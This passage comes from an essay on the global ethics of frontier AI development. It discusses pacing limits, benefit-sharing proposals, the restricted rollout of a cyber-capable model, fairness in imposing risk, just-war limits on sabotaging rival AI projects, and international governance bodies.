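
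The strength of this objection depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 and its rival's 90. If each may add 10 points a year, the gap never closes. If both must instead pause at 110, a rival gaining 10 points a year catches up a year after the leader stops. Beijing should therefore find Pachocki's common limits easier to accept than a shared speed limit. Washington may dislike them for the same reason, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Neither kind of limit would remove the American advantage in chips.

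Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will reject permanent second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but if the spiral model is right, it could also convince Beijing that pacing is one more way to hold China back.

Limits would also delay any benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks an extra year or two, used for safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the American lead is big enough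 to allow reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

Whether a delay would save lives depends heavily on the size of the danger. As a rough calculation, suppose a year's delay led to 10 million deaths by postponing cures. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Many of the experts whom Scher and colleagues cite put the total risk at around 10 percent, so a year would need to remove only about one-eightieth of it. But a year without progress on safety would not reduce the risk. Amodei thinks researchers could use the time well, because they can already learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong from today's models, which was not true of the models of 2023. Scher and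 colleagues think safety research is too immature and the problem too difficult for developers to continue, so they would stop development for as long as it takes.

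## Who is owed the benefits of new technology

Slower development would delay the benefits of AI for everyone, but at any speed those benefits may reach only some people. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) argue that when only a few have a powerful invention, the rest can lose more than the use of it. The owners may gain power over the rest (domination), or the rest may be unable to take part in the most important kinds of shared work (exclusion).

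Buchanan and colleagues illustrate exclusion with treatments that make people much better at thinking and communicating. If most people took them and began to work together in new and very productive ways, the rest would in effect become disabled. A wheelchair user who can't get into a courthouse suffers an injustice even if she lives comfortably, and they think the same would be true of people without the treatments. A communications technology could lead to domination if it let its owners sway national politics, even if nobody went hungry as a result.

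Philosophers disagree about which inequalities are unjust, but most theories condemn extreme deprivation, such as hunger or preventable disease, that people neither chose nor deserved. Buchanan and colleagues therefore start with such deprivation, then add serious exclusion and seriously unjust inequalities in political power. A country that gets a new video game two years late has no complaint on these grounds, but one whose companies can't trade abroad because they lack the AI that every customer expects might have one.

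Buchanan and colleagues doubt that bans on troubling inventions would work, because an invention's effects are hard to predict and research tends to move to countries with looser rules, as it did with human embryonic stem cells. They would rather help useful inventions spread faster.

### An institute that could license inventions

They propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which states would create by treaty. It would mainly target the high prices that companies can charge while they hold a patent, primarily by using compulsory licenses, which let other firms make a patented product without the owner's consent.

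The Institute would first put a product that was spreading too slowly on a watchlist and tell its owner privately. If nothing improved, the Institute would issue a public warning and then authorize compulsory licenses, for one to ten years and only in the countries with the problem. The owner could still avoid the licenses by cutting the product's price. Each government would decide whether to use an authorization, and the Institute could penalize companies or states that threatened a government for using one. Poor countries can already issue compulsory licenses on their own, but strong states often press them not to.

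Suppose a drug costs $10 to make, and a company sells it to a million people in one country for $100 each, for a profit of $90 million. If competitors sold it for $10, six million people might buy it, and the usual royalty of 2 to 5 percent would pay the company at most $3 million. Buchanan and colleagues want the Institute to pay more than that but less than the full monopoly profit. Paying nothing would discourage the inventions that poor people need most, while replacing the whole profit would reward monopoly pricing. If the Institute paid $40 million, five million more people would get the drug at a public cost of $8 each.

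An assembly would vote on each authorization. In one version, rich countries, developing countries, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and patent-holding firms each have eight members. Approval requires a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. If the supermajority were two-thirds, or 22 of the 32 votes, the developing countries and NGOs, with 16 votes between them, would need six more, including at least five from either the rich countries or the firms. The Institute would also offer grants, prizes and longer patents for inventions that reduce injustice.

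The philosopher Thomas Pogge would rely on rewards alone. Under his "Patent 2", a drug company could choose to publish everything about a new drug and give up its ordinary patent rights. An international fund would then pay the company in proportion to how much the drug reduced disease worldwide. This would give companies a reason to develop drugs for people too poor to pay for them, which the threat of a license cannot do.

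Buchanan and colleagues doubt that companies would choose Patent 2, because they would have to trust governments to keep paying for decades. In 1970, rich countries pledged to work toward giving 0.7 percent of their national product in aid. In 2007, only five small European countries exceeded that figure, and the United States gave 0.16 percent. Companies would also have to trust the fund to measure a drug's effect fairly, although disease can fall for many reasons and the fund would save money by underestimating the drug's share. The Institute would also need public money, but less, because it might seldom have to carry out a threat that companies found credible.

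Neither scheme suits AI well. A license to use a company's patents would not include a model's weights, the methods used to train it or the chips needed to run it. Buchanan and colleagues allow for extra payments to owners who hold unpublished information that manufacturers need, but with frontier AI, the Institute would be paying mostly for that information.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

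*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) claims that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and introduces this claim with two cases. In the seventeenth century the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. When a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other carmaker use it for free. The belt has since saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone.

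Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "advanced technology" to mean inventions that could transform many parts of life and do enormous good, as electricity did and AI may. They don't call for the benefits to be shared equally. Buchanan and colleagues think inventors have no special duty to spread their inventions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh assign duties to everyone with power over a technology, including executives and investors. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would have duties under this view.

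Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights starts from the premise that everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and education. If a technology is necessary for securing those goods, or is the best practical way to do it, people have a claim to it. The claim covers everyone in need, but it ends once their basic needs are met and doesn't extend to technology that has little to do with those needs. A natural objection is that human rights bind governments, not companies. They reply that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is able to help.

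Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this right because they thought economic development required access to science. Soviet delegates wanted the text to add that science should serve "the cause of peace". The same article protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, so it supports both sharing and reward. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but a 1966 covenant includes a similar right and binds the states that have ratified it, which include China but not the United States. Neither text specifies how large a share people should get.

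The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, holds that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. It applies to any benefit and has no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* recounts the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passerby who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond. By the same reasoning, AI companies that can help billions of people cheaply should do so.

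Frontier AI is very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that what matters is the cost relative to the benefits. Taken alone, that standard could require a company to bear almost any cost if the benefits were large enough, and some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters too. Once a model is built, letting one more person use it usually costs little, so a company may be able to charge rich customers enough to cover development and poor ones only what it costs to serve them.

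Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those with better luck should help even out people's chances, and technology is a powerful way to do so. This argument applies to everyone and to all advanced technology, for as long as birthplace shapes people's lives. Critics can agree that the inequality is unfair and still deny that anyone who didn't cause it has a duty to fix it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no decisive answer to this objection. They reply that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and they rely on their other arguments for anyone still unconvinced.

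The "global tree of knowledge" is the stock of ideas and methods that people have built up over thousands of years. AI companies draw on it and on the present-day work of miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world. On this view, the companies owe something back to everyone who contributed. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people owe nothing for benefits they merely happen to receive. That objection is weak when applied to AI companies, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell what they make from it.

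It is harder to show that everyone has contributed. A young child or a fisher on a remote island may have contributed nothing to an AI model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. That is a reason to include the child and the fisher, but it doesn't show that they have earned a share. They note that common ownership of the earth's resources, an idea with roots in Catholic social teaching, would give even people who contributed nothing a claim to the benefits.

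The last argument starts from the world economy, in which countries cooperate on a vast scale, rules carry penalties, and nobody can realistically opt out. Many philosophers think principles of justice apply to any system like that, and the present one falls far short of them. Pogge points out, for example, that whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups. Companies that profit from unjust rules should therefore help make up for them, and AI gives them a way to do so. The argument covers everyone who lives under those rules, but only while the rules remain unjust. One could object that the proper remedy is to change the rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support both reform and help from companies, since governments have been slow to change the rules.

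The five arguments are independent, so a reader who rejects four of them could still accept some duty to share. But together they support only the conclusion that everyone should get "something significant", and readers could disagree about whether a free chatbot is enough or a share of the profits is required.

### The claims of inventors and of fellow citizens

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that effort and skill can earn an inventor a larger share of the benefits. They reject only a right to keep all of them, because they see no good explanation of how making something obliges everyone else to stay away from it, especially when many people helped make it.

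One practical reason to let inventors keep much of what they earn is that it gives them an incentive to take risks. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $12 billion. Its average earnings would be $1.2 billion, more than its cost, so it is worth trying. If a levy took a quarter of the earnings, the average would fall to $900 million, and the company would drop the project, leaving nothing to share. A levy that applied only to earnings above $20 billion would not affect this project. One proposal, the Windfall Trust, would use a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for the benefit of everyone alive.

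Other philosophers accept a duty to share within a country but doubt that it extends to the whole world. John Rawls held that inequalities among fellow citizens are unjust unless they benefit the worst off, but he did not apply this principle between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that he wanted countries with decent institutions to help poorer ones only until they had such institutions too. He thought that a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and its own choices about matters such as saving and education, and that making one country compensate another for those choices would be disrespectful.

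Suppose AI makes Americans ten times as rich and Kenyans twice as rich, and Kenya has decent institutions. Rawls would not consider the gap itself unjust, but someone who accepts the argument from luck would, because nobody chooses where they are born.

Thomas Nagel limits the scope of justice more strictly than Rawls does. He thinks justice applies only where a sovereign power coerces people and does so in their name, as a state does with its citizens. Beyond that, he recognizes humanitarian duties, such as preventing starvation. David Miller gives moral weight to nationality. He accepts principles of justice between countries, but thinks they are weaker than those within a country.

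Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply to Nagel that the World Trade Organization also coerces people, since a country that refuses its rules loses access to world markets. Nagel could answer that the organization doesn't act in the name of a Kenyan farmer. But by that reasoning, an institution could escape the demands of justice by not claiming to represent the people it coerces.

Rawls, Nagel and Miller all accept duties to people in severe need, so they could agree that a life-saving AI system should reach those people. They disagree with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh over the wealth that remains once basic needs are met. Rawls also objects to inequalities that prevent countries from dealing with each other as equals. If AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, that state could dictate the terms of any treaty, so even Rawls would have reason to oppose keeping the technology in one country.

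### How sharing affects the risk of conflict

Sharing the benefits can make a race less tempting because the loser has less to fear. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control of superintelligence. Suppose two equal states agree that whoever wins will share enough to reduce W from 1 to 0.4, while σ stays at 0.1.

| | C above which to pause if the rival pauses | C above which to pause if the rival races |
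|---|---|---|
| No promise to share | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| A promise that each thinks has an even chance of holding | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| A promise that both fully believe | 0.04 | 2.95 |

A promise to share the benefits makes a pause much easier, even if the states only half believe it. But a winner that could overpower everyone else would have little reason to keep its word, so sharing that begins before anyone wins is more credible. The usual objection to sharing, that it makes inventors try less hard, is also weaker here because a little less effort might be an advantage in a race toward dangerous AI.

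Sharing a technology can also spread the ability to do harm. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Most countries have kept their commitments. But India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules.

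A hospital can treat patients with imported medical isotopes without learning how to make a bomb, while a country with its own enrichment plant has overcome a main obstacle to making one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar distinction for AI. If publishing a technology would be dangerous, its developers can provide tools or services instead. For instance, a company could use a model to design a vaccine and give away the vaccine but not the model.

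People who depend on a service can lose it whenever the provider or its government decides. Open-weight models solve that problem, because nobody can take back a model that a health ministry has downloaded. But criminals can keep their copies too, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, keeping a dangerous model closed may not delay the spread of its abilities for long. Open weights also narrow the leader's advantage in models but not in chips, so poor countries may still need to rent computers to run the largest models.

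### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, all American, would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. They included Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

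Those without access to Mythos Preview could not get an equally capable model elsewhere. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of cyber ability, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

The program protected many people who never had access to the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it. A clinic in Nairobi with such a firewall can install the update and be as safe from that flaw as a bank in New York. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

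Inspecting shared software with Anthropic's Mythos model benefits everyone, but a bank or tax office also runs programs that nobody else uses, and those were inspected only if the owner had access to the model. Large American banks got access first, while European and British banks had to wait, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, who wanted access for "all relevant institutions" to avoid distorting competition.

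Poorer regions had less bargaining power. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African organization in the program. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access after talks. It also warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security.

Each principle would have required something different:

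| Principle | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Early help for hospitals, water and power wherever an attack would threaten lives |
| Beneficence | Whatever access would prevent the most harm |
| Luck of birth | Selection without regard to country, and extra help for poor defenders |
| Tree of knowledge | A return to the people whose public code and research the model drew on |
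| Global economic justice | Priority for countries that trade and financial rules already disadvantage |
| Rawls | Help for poor countries until their basic institutions were secure |
| Thomas Nagel | Humanitarian protection abroad, but no equal access |

None of these principles required Anthropic to release the model to everyone in April, since attackers would have had it too. Beneficence comes closest to supporting what Anthropic did. The company chose partners whose software many others rely on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the organizations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Putting American banks ahead of foreign hospitals is harder to defend on grounds of human rights or luck. Anthropic could say that it had to start with organizations it could check quickly, which might justify a delay of some weeks. But it also had a strategic aim. It wrote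 that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

The Institute that Buchanan and colleagues propose would authorize licenses only where competition would remove the obstacle to access. It could not have done much here, because the obstacle was danger rather than price. Its procedures would still have been useful, since it would have had to publish its reasons, hear objections and allow appeals.

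A larger program carries more risk, but careful vetting can offset it. If each organization has a 1 percent chance a year of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 39 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. If better checks cut each organization's risk to 0.1 percent, the chance with 200 falls to 18 percent, less than half the chance with 50 under the weaker checks.

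Anthropic expanded the program in June, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and in October it let qualified security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which verified the identities of thousands of individual defenders and gave them enhanced cyber tools. Such programs make nationality matter less, but those who join late have less time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. On that forecast, a team that got access in October had two to eight months to prepare.

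Access to the model would not have been enough for a poor hospital. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and repairing security flaws rather than finding them. A hospital with no security staff might gain more from a paid engineer than from the model.

People who get access can also lose it. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that it disagreed with the decision. A hospital in Seoul that used Fable 5 would have lost it that day under an order South Korea had no say in. This is the kind of domination that worries Buchanan and colleagues, and it would remain so even if Washington had good reasons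 for the order or never issued another. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing. Such a body could protect foreign users from a sudden cutoff only if the US government agreed to limit its own power to order one.

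## Who may impose risks on others, and who gets a say

A hospital in Seoul that lost Fable 5 because of an American order had at least chosen to use the model, but AI can also endanger people who never use it. If two states race and one loses control of a superintelligence, the disaster will spread to other countries. A fisher in Peru would face it despite having had no say in the race, and she might gain little if the race went well.

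### Three tests for imposing a risk

Governments and engineers often judge a risky project by adding up its expected benefits and harms. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this method ignores who bears the harm. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only repairman, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If she vents the gas, each of 10,000 neighbors has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about ten of them will probably die. Sending the repairman has the lower expected death toll, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the repairman.

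The sum is also most useful for decisions that governments make many times, such as those on road safety, because good and bad luck even out. Nothing could even out a nuclear war, as Hansson points out, or the loss of control of a superintelligence.

He starts instead from the idea that nobody may put another person at risk without a special justification, and considers whether consent could be one. Requiring consent would rule out a frontier race, because neither Washington nor Beijing has asked the rest of the world, but it would also rule out almost everything else. If everyone could veto every risk, one resident could stop all driving in her town, and a patient waiting for an AI-designed cure could veto a pause in AI development.

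Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Suppose a person could double her income by accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. She might accept if she judges by the average outcome, but she would refuse if she tries to avoid the worst one. Hansson thinks nobody has shown that people who reason so differently would reach an agreement.

Another test allows a risk only if each person who bears it can expect to gain more than she loses. Suppose that racing, compared with slower development, adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of dying in an AI disaster, but also brings cures sooner, which adds half a year to the life of anyone who can get them. An 80-year-old in Boston with eight years left loses 0.08 years on average and gains 0.5. A child in rural Malawi with 60 years left loses 0.6 years on average and gains perhaps 0.1 if the cures reach her clinic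 late. Racing fails the test because the child can expect to lose more than she gains. Driving fails it too, because strangers' cars endanger people who get no benefit from them.

Hansson's own approach is to judge whole systems of risk. People can accept the danger from other drivers because they may drive too. They can also exchange different risks, as when each of two towns has a factory that makes something the other uses. Such a system can still be unfair. Workers in dangerous jobs would have a complaint if they were barely better off than they would be outside society while a protected class took most of the gains. Hansson therefore allows a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person who bears it.

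A frontier AI race exposes most countries to risks that they can hardly impose in return. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN report that about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. A defender of the race could reply that people everywhere use vaccines and satellites that others took risks to develop, and may one day use AI medicine too. That defense works only if the racing states share the gains fairly and do what they can to reduce the danger.

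In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or make decisions about it. In an AI race, the head of an American AI company does all three, while most Peruvians bear the risk, may benefit a little and have no say in the decisions.

Each racing state can fairly blame its rival for the risk that would remain even if it stopped racing. But that doesn't justify the risk its own racing adds, and it is a poor excuse for a state that has never offered to stop if its rival does.

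### Papaioannou's principles for just innovation

Hansson's rule gives little guidance on who should decide what to invent. Theo Papaioannou, who studies innovation and development at Britain's Open University, thinks justice depends on who makes that decision as well as on who gets the results. In *Innovation and Development in Search of a Political Theory of Justice* (2012), he criticizes Buchanan and colleagues, who proposed the licensing institute, for relying on profit as the incentive to invent. As long as companies invent for profit, he argues, spreading the gains more equally will weaken their reason to invent. He seeks forms of equality that would help more people innovate, as better schools might.

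In later work he proposes three principles:

- **Equity:** people have equal moral worth and should be able to deal with each other as equals when they create and share technology.
- **Recognition:** everyone's basic needs deserve equal respect.
- **Participation:** everyone has an equal right to take part in their society's innovation.

Equity would require that a government paying for AI research refuse terms that let one company control who may use the results. Recognition would require that a foundation choosing between a tool for corporate lawyers and one that diagnoses malaria consider whose basic needs each would meet, as well as who could pay. Participation would let nurses and patients help decide, before engineers design a diagnostic system, whether a hospital needs one.

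These duties fall on the politicians, executives and heads of foundations who choose what research to fund. In the essay *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, the philosopher Alex John London (2024) notes that the standard American rules for research ethics govern how scientists treat the people they study, and rarely cover these funders. Under the rules, reviewers also judge studies one at a time, so a dozen cancer trials could each pass review even if all twelve served the needs of better-off patients. Similarly, each frontier AI model might pass a review even if the combined risk from all of them was too high.

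Papaioannou prefers his principles to ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society and measures real ones against it. Rawls, for example, asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Papaioannou thinks this method might produce fair principles but cannot be used in practice, because real people know their own interests. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he would start with an actual injustice, find its cause, try a remedy and revise it if it failed.

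One of his examples is the dispute over AIDS drugs in South Africa. In 1996 researchers found that three drugs together could control HIV, but under patent they cost more than $10,000 per patient. South Africa passed a law in 1997 that allowed cheaper copies and imports, and 39 drug companies sued. Campaigners could see what was wrong without a complete theory of justice, and they made the lawsuit so embarrassing that the companies dropped it.

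Critics reply that without some idea of a just society, nobody can tell an improvement from any other change. The AIDS case suggests that people can often recognize a serious wrong without such an idea. But trying remedies and correcting them is a poor way to handle a risk that might leave nobody able to make corrections. Participation doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Papaioannou acknowledges that activists have blocked genetically modified crops and gene therapies that might have done a great deal for social justice.

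### Whether everyone affected should have a voice

Papaioannou's right to participate applies within a society. The all-affected principle extends it to anyone a decision affects, wherever they live. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to this idea in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all humanity", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

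Robert Nozick objected to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. Supporters can respond by limiting the principle to decisions that threaten something people have a right to, such as their lives. The narrower principle would still cover an AI race.

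It is also hard to say who a decision will affect before it is made. A dangerous training run affects Peruvians if it goes ahead, but perhaps not if the government stops it. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means everyone on earth.

Equal votes might not be fair either. Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of the world's population, so the other four-fifths could vote for a pause in AI development whose economic costs would fall mainly on those two countries. Votes could be weighted by how much each person has at stake, but people would exaggerate. Children and future generations, who have the most years to lose, could not vote.

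People could still have a say without a vote, through rights to know about a risk, to object and to hear the reasons for a decision. These rights would not give Peru a veto over an American training run, but they would make it harder for the US government to ignore the danger to Peruvians.

### Whether a state may sabotage a rival's project

A government might claim that sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds would protect everyone. Just war theory, which recent popes have questioned, sets conditions for such an attack. Spoiling a training run with malware does less harm than bombing a data center, so it needs less justification, but the same conditions are relevant.

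**Just cause.** The clearest just cause is defense against an attack that has begun or is about to begin, and training a model is not an attack. The philosopher Michael Walzer would allow earlier action against a state that clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, if waiting would greatly increase the danger. But intent is hard to prove when the same model could design medicines or weapons. Fear of falling behind is not enough. Stopping a project that is about to escape control is a better cause, because such an accident could kill people everywhere, whatever the developers intended. A state running an equally dangerous project would have little standing to make that argument.

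Force meets the **necessity** condition only if it can achieve its aim and no less harmful method is available. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Scholars still dispute whether the attack helped, because Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret weapons program. Attacking a data center could likewise lead a state to continue its AI project in secret.

**Proportionality** requires that the expected good of sabotage outweigh the expected harm, including harm to bystanders. Suppose a rival's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would kill a billion people. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it works it reduces the danger by only a fifth, because the rival eventually rebuilds. It therefore prevents 10 million deaths on average. If it also carries a 5 percent chance of a war that would kill 300 million, it causes 15 million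 deaths on average and is disproportionate. If the chance of war is 2 percent, it causes 6 million and could be justified. Malware can also spread beyond its target. Stuxnet was built to wreck Iranian centrifuges but infected computers in many other countries.

The **last resort** condition requires a state to try reasonable peaceful options first. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel only in September 2026 and have not agreed on any limit to AI development, so neither could plausibly claim to have exhausted diplomacy. The condition also conflicts with a strategy of sabotage, because sabotage works best early.

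A state could meet the condition of last resort by making serious offers and being refused. Just cause and proportionality are harder to meet, because the attacker would need to know how dangerous its rival's project was and how the rival would respond. The attacker would also be judging its own case, while people in other countries would share the risk of war.

### The bodies that could give others a voice

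Several international bodies now give other countries some part in decisions about AI, but none can stop a frontier project.

| Body | Members | Role | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Summarize research | Preliminary report |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states | Discuss policy | A summary by its chairs |
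| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding states | Promote cooperation and help countries use AI | Founding agreement, which China has ratified |
| G7 summit | Seven rich democracies, the EU and guests | Coordinate policy | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 national leaders, UN officials and executives | Widen access to AI | First meeting |

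The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in 2025. It voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint the panel's members for three years from February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's ties to a state-owned bank could be a conflict of interest. The panel nonetheless includes two American nominees, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

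The panel's report attributes the AI divide between countries to unequal influence over how AI develops, as well as unequal access. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate AI's speed and direction. But the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

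The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United States sent a White House adviser, although it had earlier rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The chairs' summary, which is not a treaty, lists areas of "emerging convergence", such as the need to help countries that lack computing power and skills. The Assembly has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

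China proposed WAICO in 2025 and will host it in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in July 2026, none of them Western. By November it had 38 founding members, but only China had ratified the agreement and the organization was not yet fully operating, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion whose participants saw the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments.

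The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. After the US government's hold on Fable 5, many of the group's 24 signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Participants in the same discussion worried that the two groups could divide AI governance into American and Chinese camps. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, so at least one country doesn't see them as mutually exclusive.

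AI companies sometimes have more access to the leaders of powerful states than most governments do. At the G7 summit in France in June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms had a working lunch with the G7 leaders. Only a few countries outside the group, including Kenya and India, took part in the summit.

### Objections to giving everyone a say

Global bodies are slow. Ten months will pass between the Dialogue's two sessions. The panel reports that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, so it could grow roughly threefold to sixfold before the delegates meet again. To avoid discussing every new model, governments could agree in advance on which dangers require a warning or a halt. They could leave urgent decisions to a smaller standing body, though none exists yet.

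Powerful states can also block decisions they dislike. The United States and China can each veto binding decisions in the Security Council. The United States could not stop the General Assembly from appointing the panel, but the Assembly has no power to bind the United States. Countries outside the race have some leverage. The European Union can set rules for any company that sells AI to Europeans, and the Netherlands can restrict exports of chip-making machines. But this leverage is limited, since the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months in 2026.

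Governments may not represent their people, especially where citizens cannot vote them out. The General Assembly also gives Tuvalu and India one vote each, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This may reflect a gap between governments and their citizens, although the groups that sent in comments may not represent the public either. Panels of ordinary people chosen by lottery, like the 100-member global citizens' assembly on climate change in 2021, could supplement governments. Such a panel could not enforce its views, but it could show when governments and their citizens want different things.

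Few governments have experts who can judge a frontier model. The UN panel helps by giving every government the same evidence. Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should accept it. Hansson adds that experts make mistakes, so a person who allows for this may reasonably worry more than they do. A delegate from Peru doesn't need to understand how a model works to ask who would pay for the damage if its developers were wrong.

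## Ethical traditions that make peace or harmony the aim

Suppose the delegate from Peru gets everything she could ask for. The racing states share the gains from AI, promise to pay for any damage and give other countries a say. The United States and China could still be enemies, each holding back only because it fears the other's missiles. This would break no rule that limits harm until someone attacked, and no rule that divides benefits if the shares were fair. But Catholic social teaching, much Confucian philosophy and a 2021 agreement at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, aim at good relations between peoples, and by that standard a truce that rests on fear is better than war but is not yet peace.

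### What Pope Leo means by disarming AI

In May 2026 the Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter) on AI and human dignity. It contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and their tower ended in confusion. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. The pope calls the result harmony and distinguishes it from uniformity. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he signed the encyclical exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's on the industrial revolution.

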